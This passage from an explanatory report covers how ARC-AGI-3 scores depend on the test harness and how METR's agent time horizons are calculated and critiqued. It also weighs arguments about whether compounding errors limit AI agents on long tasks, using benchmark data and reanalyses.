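| 4 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 8.05/15, or 53.7%. If the agent had finished level 5 in 50 actions, that level would have scored (40/50)² = 0.64, and the game score would have been 75%. An agent that completes only the first four levels can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays them.

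Squaring heavily penalizes wasted actions. An agent that finishes every level using a little over twice as many actions as the baseline scores 20%, and so does one that matches the baseline on the first two levels but never finishes the third. The total alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent was inefficient or got stuck.

The human reference of 100% isn't an average person's score either, because people who fail a level are excluded from that level's baseline. The baseline for the last level of a hard game can come from just two people out of 14. OpenAI estimated from the official game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but this one is plausible because fewer than half of the attempts reached the end.

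The original baseline was stricter because it used the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize changed it after finding a level where an early guess could rule out the shortest solution, which meant the baseline partly rewarded luck. This change and the new limit of 1.15 together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

Counting actions is reasonable if each one is risky or expensive, as when a robot might break something. But the score ignores thinking, so a model can write thousands of words before each move without lowering its score. A person is timed and paid for finishing, with no bonus for saving moves, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. Some participants did restart levels to find a shorter solution, but people would probably have used fewer actions if ARC Prize had paid them to.

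### From under 1% to nearly 100% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models on the hidden games, with 0.5%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on September 3, gives two sets of scores for the model. One set came from the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for models from different companies, and the other came from the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for keeping a model's earlier reasoning. The table shows the score and the cost of playing all the hidden test games at four levels of reasoning effort.

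| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The best-known figure, 99.9%, is the highest of several similar scores. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the differences among the adapter scores may well be due to chance. In the maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

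More reasoning made the runs cheaper, because Astra then needed fewer actions and so fewer calls to the model. Astra still cost more than a person, though how much more depends on how the person's cost is measured. The test set has 55 games, so the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. Participants attempted about nine games in a session, so each attempt cost ARC Prize roughly $14 in basic pay, plus $5 for a success. Measured by pay, Astra cost about 20 times as much as a person. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity to run a human brain on mains power would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. By that measure, Astra cost about 500,000 times as much.

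ARC Prize released a further round of results on December 4, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, summarizes:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the separate competition for open-source systems that run offline, the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. At the launch in March, every commercial model scored at least 99 points below the human reference. By December, scores among the leading models depended more on the harness than on the model.

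### Why the harness mattered so much

OpenAI couldn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 and examined the problem in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

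The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 full grids. A person takes about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so by the end of a level that long, the model's record no longer included the start.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between actions and, instead of deleting old messages, summarized the long history, a method called *compaction* that Codex also uses. With these two settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

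By September, ARC Prize's standard harness let a model carry forward notes it had selected, and the gap was still 36 points at maximum effort. Notes help only if they include the details that will matter later. In an unfamiliar game, a player often finds out at level 4 that a detail from level 2 was important.

Preserved reasoning may not explain all of the gain. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That setting should have left little private reasoning to preserve, so part of the gain probably comes from how the adapter handles a long history.

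How the game is presented may matter too. People saw colored pictures, while OpenAI notes that its models received each grid as text. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the hidden games at launch, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. Some of the original puzzles depend on spatial reasoning, so the copies weren't exact and may have been easier. Still, the result suggests that the low scores in the spring weren't due to poor planning alone.

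### Does the score belong to the model or to the whole system?

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the software. Constantin warns against the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models ran in different harnesses.

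But the harness doesn't explain the whole score. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it similar help with memory, while Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's own harness, without that help. Memory helps a model more when the model forms useful ideas to store, so we can't divide the 99.9% exactly between the model and the harness.

ARC Prize had good reason to be strict about harnesses. An engineer who knows the games can build strategies into the software, so the score partly measures the engineer's knowledge. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In a more realistic case, researchers at Duke University built a harness with three public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a different game, but on yet another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

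In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The system scored 99% on the public games without any change to the models. However, whenever it scored below 80 on a game, the team ran that game again with a different model and kept the better result. The human players had one attempt, so this score isn't comparable with theirs.

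The Provider Adapter is a different kind of help because it supplies memory but no advice about the games. The Decoder reports that Chollet made a similar distinction. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, while acknowledging "a potential parity issue" when companies use different ones. Using one interface for everyone doesn't guarantee parity either. The Decoder suggests that ARC Prize's older connection to OpenAI's models may have lacked features that Anthropic's models already had.

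ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, which it uses to answer different questions. The adapter is better for comparing models with people, because the participants in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who had to start each move from a page of notes would also have played badly. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under similar conditions, and it shows how much a model depends on its usual software. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness.

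Even the standard score of 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, though the figures come from different games. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which are harder. It called the hidden games much more difficult in its technical report, but its later testing policy describes the public ones as harder than those used for Astra.

### Comparing how people and models plan

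An action count reflects several abilities, because the player has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and then plan. The technical report partly separates these by comparing the best first attempts with the shortest solution available to someone who already knows the game. First-time players need the extra actions to find out how the game works. A system that takes as many actions as people do could still explore better and plan worse than they do.

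ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined records of 160 runs by two models that scored below 0.5%. The models were often right about the effect of a single action but wrong about the game as a whole. Astra, by contrast, turned the games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. Such notes are useful evidence, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the computation behind its choices.

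Carlos Correa, Mark Ho and colleagues suggested in *Humans Decompose Tasks by Trading Off Utility and Computational Cost* (2023) that people divide up a task by choosing subgoals that make planning easier without making the resulting plan much worse. These researchers are not the team that compared Gemini with classical planners.

Suppose a journey takes six moves, with three options at each step. Someone who considers every sequence has to check 3⁶ = 729 of them. If the person first picks a halfway point, the journey splits into two parts of three moves each, with only 27 + 27 = 54 sequences to check. But the journey gets longer if the halfway point isn't on the shortest route. In the team's model, the value of a set of subgoals is the quality of the plans it leads to minus the effort of finding them, averaged over the tasks a person might face.

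The researchers calculated what this predicts for all 11,117 ways to connect eight locations. They then had 806 people each learn to move around one of 30 such networks and asked them which locations they would use as subgoals. This account fitted the answers better than two rival theories did, but not as well as the simple rule of choosing locations that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places.

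Two buildings, each with an entrance hall and three other rooms, illustrate the rule. Within each building, every room has a door to every other room, and a bridge joins the two halls. If one hall is left out, the remaining seven rooms form 21 pairs. For 12 of those pairs, the shortest route passes through that hall, because it connects the three other rooms on its side to the four rooms on the other. No shortest route passes through an ordinary room on the way to another room. The rule therefore picks the entrance halls, as most people probably would. According to the team's theory, the rule is sensible because a person can reuse the same few subgoals for many journeys instead of searching afresh each time.

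Language models face a similar trade-off. ADaPT divides a task only after a failure, and Liu and colleagues found that unnecessary splitting could multiply the number of tokens without improving the result. But in both cases engineers designed the rule for when to split. Researchers could give a model the same eight-location networks, ask for its subgoals, and check whether its routes pass through them. They could also limit the number of tokens it may write and see whether it relies more on subgoals, as the theory predicts planners will when thinking takes more effort.

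Choosing a different subgoal from a person's wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. With eight locations, a computer can check every route almost instantly, so it has little to gain from using the bridge as a subgoal. The best subgoals depend on what is hard for the planner, and that differs between a person and a model with a perfect record of every room it has visited.

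## How long are the tasks agents can finish, measured in human working time?

People played each ARC-AGI-3 game for half an hour at most, but agents also attempt jobs that would take a person days. METR compares agents on such jobs by their *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a person when METR predicts that the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon at the 50% rate has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

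### From human times to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1, the set of tasks it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to jobs of about 30 hours, and a program scores each result. METR calculates a horizon in five steps:

1. People attempt each task while METR times them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number at about four attempts per task.
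2. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the other times. With three successes, it multiplies the times and takes the cube root.
3. The agent attempts each task, usually six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

Suppose three people finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and a fourth gives up after three hours. The geometric mean of the three successful times is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes. The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples, because someone who takes twice as long as usual and someone who takes half as long cancel out.

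The curve in step 4 has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *t* is the human time in minutes and *p* is the agent's chance of success. The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. α sets the odds on a one-minute task, and β sets how quickly they fall each time the task gets twice as long. At 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, which gives a horizon of 2 to the power α/β.

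For a fictional agent with α = 4.85 and β = 0.693, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. With this β, the odds halve whenever the human time doubles:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 32 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 128 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 512 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 32 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The gap can be much wider for real agents. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were almost five hours at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

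The two figures aren't independent, because both come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR pointed out that if an agent gets better at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has become no worse at any task.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things.

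An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of finishing tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who uses an agent like this for the same kind of job every day may therefore find it almost perfectly reliable or nearly useless, depending on the job.

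The human times come from professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can, but they have never seen the project before. Someone who already knows the code might finish much sooner, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

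Most jobs also differ from these tasks in kind. METR rates its tasks on 16 signs of messiness. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average task has 3.2 of these signs and none has more than eight. The tasks have a clear scope and need little outside information. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR expects horizons in different kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude.

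### Why a long task must resist splitting

METR counts solving 1,000 mathematics problems that would each take a person an hour as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. The fictional agent above would solve about 680 of the problems without having to plan more than an hour's work at a time. METR treats a search through millions of words the same way, because many people could each take a share of the text.

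METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The concert website was a small example, since repairing the date filter could have broken the newsletter. Such a task requires the agent to find the subproblems, track how they depend on each other, and change the plan when a result contradicts it.

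By this standard, the million-move Tower of Hanoi that Meyerson and colleagues completed is hardly a long task, because each call to the model had to produce only one move. A person making one move per second would still need more than seven working weeks to finish it.

How long a task takes a person depends on more than planning. A task can take a week because it has hundreds of connected steps, or because it depends on one idea that is hard to find. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it wrote that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for single steps. If so, a longer horizon probably reflects better planning, but the number alone can't separate planning from knowledge.

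### From four minutes to a working week

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an estimated horizon of about four minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, which is about five doublings in 29 months.

By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. In January, it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable, because there were still too few tasks long enough to find the point where the agent's success rate fell to 50%.

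METR published new results on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on whether AI can speed up AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

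If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is about 17 times GPT-5's, or just over four doublings in about 13 months, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven months METR estimated in 2025.

The new figure has a weaker basis than the older ones in one respect. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so a task listed as "a working week" is usually one that someone familiar with it thinks would take a week. The times are estimated because even four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, and some of those attempts would fail.

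### Tasks that need judgment

All of these tasks have results that can be checked. METR's November update also included a few tasks where the quality of the work is a matter of judgment, and the models did worse on them.

In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of them useful. Their ratings still improved over a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Both statements can be true if the borderline designs were promising but the staff would not have used them.

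In the other task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing an evaluation is a planning task with very little feedback along the way. An agent repairing a website can run a test after each change, but the designer of an evaluation often finds out whether it works only after other people have run it and read the records. The Apple team that published *The Illusion of Thinking*, for example, learned from critics that some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution. An agent designing an evaluation has to foresee such faults because they won't produce an error message.

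The lack of quick feedback also affects training. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer and reward the correct ones. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

The size of the gap is unclear because METR had only a few judgment tasks and a rating such as "borderline" can't be converted into hours. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Still, the result agrees with METR's earlier finding that agents look much weaker when people review all of their work than when a program runs tests on it.

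### What happens to the failed human attempts

METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. In HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the longer tasks, 61% of human attempts succeeded, and 110 of 189 tasks had at least one success. For the other 79 tasks, METR uses an estimate by the task's author or someone else who knows the task. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of all tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

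Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. In the earlier example, the fourth person gave up after three hours, so finishing would have taken them longer than that. Even if we count their time as three hours, the geometric mean of all four times is 79 minutes instead of 60. An agent that succeeds at this task half the time should get credit for a task of at least 79 minutes.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this and other uncertainties in the human times. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Treating the human times as uncertain made the margins of error 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

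With an error of up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, an estimated horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR underestimated every human time by the same proportion, it would underestimate every agent's horizon by that proportion too, and the growth from one agent to the next would stay the same. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by just over four months.

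METR's estimate of the doubling time could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. They would finish those tasks faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should. Since the horizons of recent agents depend mostly on long tasks, the true growth would be faster than estimated. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and asked METR for it.

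Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need for similar work in a regular job, because the people it hires are new to each project. The two biases need separate corrections, since one comes from who finished the task and the other from what they knew when they started.

### Is a tenfold increase always the same size?

Even if the human times are right, the curve may be wrong. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's results for 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a flexible curve, *f*(log₂ *t*), which can be steep in some places and flat in others but can never go down.

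The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, the researchers divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups. They fitted the curve on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The flexible curve predicted results better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Horizons changed most for GPT-4 and other models in the 2-to-15-minute range. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided.

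The reanalysis therefore weakens claims about the size of particular early gains more than it weakens the overall trend, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good record of how much the models have improved at this set of tasks, even where its times are slightly off.

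Their data stopped at tasks of about 30 hours. The curve may not stay straight beyond that point, and it could have another flat stretch between a day and a week. METR's newest results depend on tasks of this length.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its method, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected those of earlier models less. It warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as agents approached the top of the task set. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four curves for the growth in horizons over time fit METR's data about equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

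### What the curve can't show about a single run

A horizon curve might offer clues about how an agent fails during a task. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its success rate would halve each time the task grew by the length of its horizon. An agent with a 128-minute horizon would then succeed at about 6% of 512-minute tasks. METR's type of curve gave 20% in the example above. This could suggest that agents become less likely to make a fatal mistake as a task goes on, perhaps because they notice and correct their errors.

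But the agent could also score 20% by always solving the same one in five of the 512-minute tasks and never solving the others. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's records of individual runs, argues that horizon curves can't distinguish these explanations and that researchers need repeated runs of the same task to do so.

METR's published repeated runs suggest that differences between tasks explain a good part of the pattern. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent and each had the chance of success that the straight-line curve predicts, all of an agent's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so it may lack something the task requires rather than just having had bad luck on one of many steps.

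*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two kinds of curve on mathematical programming problems and found that they ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The paper treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark rather than a measurement of how a model's reasoning breaks down, because the horizon depends on which tasks and people are chosen.

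### Comparing agents with what people achieve

The 50% success rate used in METR's usual figure has no special connection to human performance. In METR's own data, people also succeed less often on longer tasks, and their fitted success rate on the longest ones is about 22%. GPT-5 already had a longer time horizon than the people METR timed, at both the 50% and 80% success rates.

An alternative is to ask how long a task can be before people become more reliable than the agent. This requires a second curve for people, with its own α and β. The human-relative horizon is the point where the two curves cross:

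log₂ *t* = (α − αₕ) / (β − βₕ),

where the small *h* marks the values for people. On METR's data, GPT-5's curve crosses the human one at about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. GPT-5 is more reliable than these people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

Up to late 2025, this horizon doubled about every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every seven months. The agents were already better than people on short tasks, so α was greater than αₕ. As their success rates on long tasks came closer to the human rates, the denominator in the formula approached zero, which made the horizon grow faster.

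That also makes the result extremely unstable. Suppose α is 2 higher for an agent than for people, and β is 0.2 higher. The curves cross at 2¹⁰ minutes, or about 17 hours. If β is only 0.05 higher, they cross at 2⁴⁰ minutes, or about two million years. For Claude Opus 4.5, the calculation gave 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. This result means that the agent's curve was above the human curve over the whole range of tasks METR had tested, and should not be read as a duration.

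The human curve may understate how well people can do on long tasks. METR has warned that the people it timed didn't have strong incentives to succeed, so some may have given up on long tasks they could have finished. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would fall from 444 billion minutes to 36.

Forecasts based on this measure change much less. With METR's existing human data, the trend pointed to agents overtaking people on tasks of every length by about the middle of 2026. Assuming people succeed at 50% or 80% of the longest tasks, instead of 22%, moved the date into 2027. But these forecasts extend the human curve to tasks far longer than the ones people attempted. For month-long tasks, the curve implies that only 3% of people would succeed, which may be realistic for a difficult proof but surely not for ordinary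 programming.

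## Can steady gains bring AI planning to the human level?

Forecasts that AI agents will overtake people on tasks of every length extrapolate from a trend. Whether the trend can continue depends partly on why agents fail at long tasks. If each step carries a small risk of a slip, ordinary gains in accuracy will let agents complete much longer tasks, but fewer slips won't help if agents lack an ability that the task requires.

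### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

An agent that corrects no mistakes completes *n* independent steps with probability *p*ⁿ, where *p* is its accuracy per step. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the length at which an agent still succeeds at that rate:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
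|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to explain how fast progress can look slow. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy on single steps can handle twice as many steps, though a short test might not detect the improvement. The next doubling takes only a quarter of a percentage point. The length of the tasks that agents finish can therefore grow steadily while their gains on short tests shrink.

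The last column is less encouraging. An agent that is 99.9% accurate on each step has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, but it can complete only about ten steps with 99% reliability.

### Do errors put long tasks out of reach?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same mathematics to reach the opposite conclusion. In slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University, including one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", he considered a model that writes one token at a time. Each token has some probability *e* of taking the answer off course. If these errors are independent and the model can't recover, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this.

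The two sides agree on the arithmetic. LeCun keeps the accuracy fixed and makes the task longer, while Sinha and colleagues keep the success rate fixed and raise the accuracy. The formula can't be used to predict which case will better match the future.

LeCun's assumptions would also rule out most human work. Someone with a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake each minute, and no way to correct it, would finish a 40-hour week only 9% of the time. People finish such weeks because they notice and correct most of their mistakes. If an agent corrects a share *c* of its errors, its rate of uncorrected errors falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *c*). For an agent with 99% accuracy per step, correcting nine errors out of ten raises the task length it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as raising its accuracy to 99.9%.

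Later results count against the claim that long tasks stay out of reach. Gemini 3.1 Pro has written valid plans with hundreds of steps, and the MAKER system made more than a million correct moves in a row. But MAKER relied on votes and a new model call for each move, and a defender of LeCun could fairly call this the redesign he had asked for. His argument also still applies to errors that nobody detects, since votes and tests can't repair a plan whose author has misunderstood what the customer wants.

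### Carrying out a plan that someone else wrote

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether models can keep executing a task that requires no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers provided both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model could fail only at execution. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong.

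All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance wouldn't have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so the model's accuracy must have dropped over successive turns. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones that had started just as well, which suggests that size improves reliability as well as knowledge. The researchers tested at most four sizes per family, so they didn't try to fit a scaling law.

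The models might have become less accurate because the prompt was getting longer, or because it contained more of their own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. When the history had no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, and making the models larger didn't help. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. People, by contrast, usually get better at a routine as they repeat it.

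Both arguments assume that errors are independent. Self-conditioning violates that assumption in LeCun's favor, because one mistake makes the next more likely. Reasoning models didn't show this effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training had rewarded success at a task, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. They also worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the prompt also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

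In another test, the models received many words at once and had to return the total of the numbers they stood for. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error every 10,000 steps. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps without writing out its reasoning, while the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100.

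These experiments are good evidence that familiar methods, such as larger models and training in reasoning, can make execution far more reliable. But they don't test how well models find a difficult plan, because every turn had one correct action and the dictionary didn't change when the model used it. Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks.

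### Do agents have a half-life?

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measured them in minutes of human working time instead. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the agent's half-life. This rule fitted METR's early results well. Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the task. On this account, steady gains are enough, because halving the risk per minute doubles the half-life and no task length poses a special barrier.

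Later analyses used a more flexible curve, in which the success rate is exp(−(*t*/*c*)^κ). Here *c* sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. When κ is 1, the curve is the same as Ord's. When κ is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites Hamilton's 2026 estimates of κ, which are about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In the same year, Ord accepted that agents' risk of failure probably isn't constant.

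The difference in shape matters most on long tasks. The table shows what each curve predicts for a person or agent with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks.

| Length of task | Constant risk (κ = 1) | Leading model (κ = 0.75) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 14% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 0.4% | 14% |

An agent that equals people on one-hour tasks would therefore do better than people on short tasks and far worse on long ones. This could mean people recover from mistakes better than agents do.

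But as Ord noted in 2025, differences between tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on one kind of task and eight hours on another, and a test contains equal numbers of both. On two-hour tasks, its success rates are 6% and 84%, or 45% overall. On eight-hour tasks, they are practically zero and 50%, or 25% overall. A single half-life that gave 45% at two hours would give only 4% at eight hours. The human curve may be flat for a similar reason, if people who know a field finish most of its tasks while others give up early.

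If the mixed version is right, as METR's repeated runs suggest, developers would instead have to extend agents' abilities one kind of task at a time. With enough kinds of task, average performance could still rise smoothly, so a smooth trend doesn't show that a steadily falling rate of slips caused it.

### Success rates in OpenAI's own research

Designers choose benchmark tasks partly because a program can score them. The work that people hand to agents during an ordinary week has no such filter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how far coding agents speed up AI research inside the company, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes its figures for tasks that agents completed without human help:

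| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

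OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure the agents' ability alone. Researchers may have given agents harder jobs as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the progress, or learned which jobs suit agents, which would exaggerate it.

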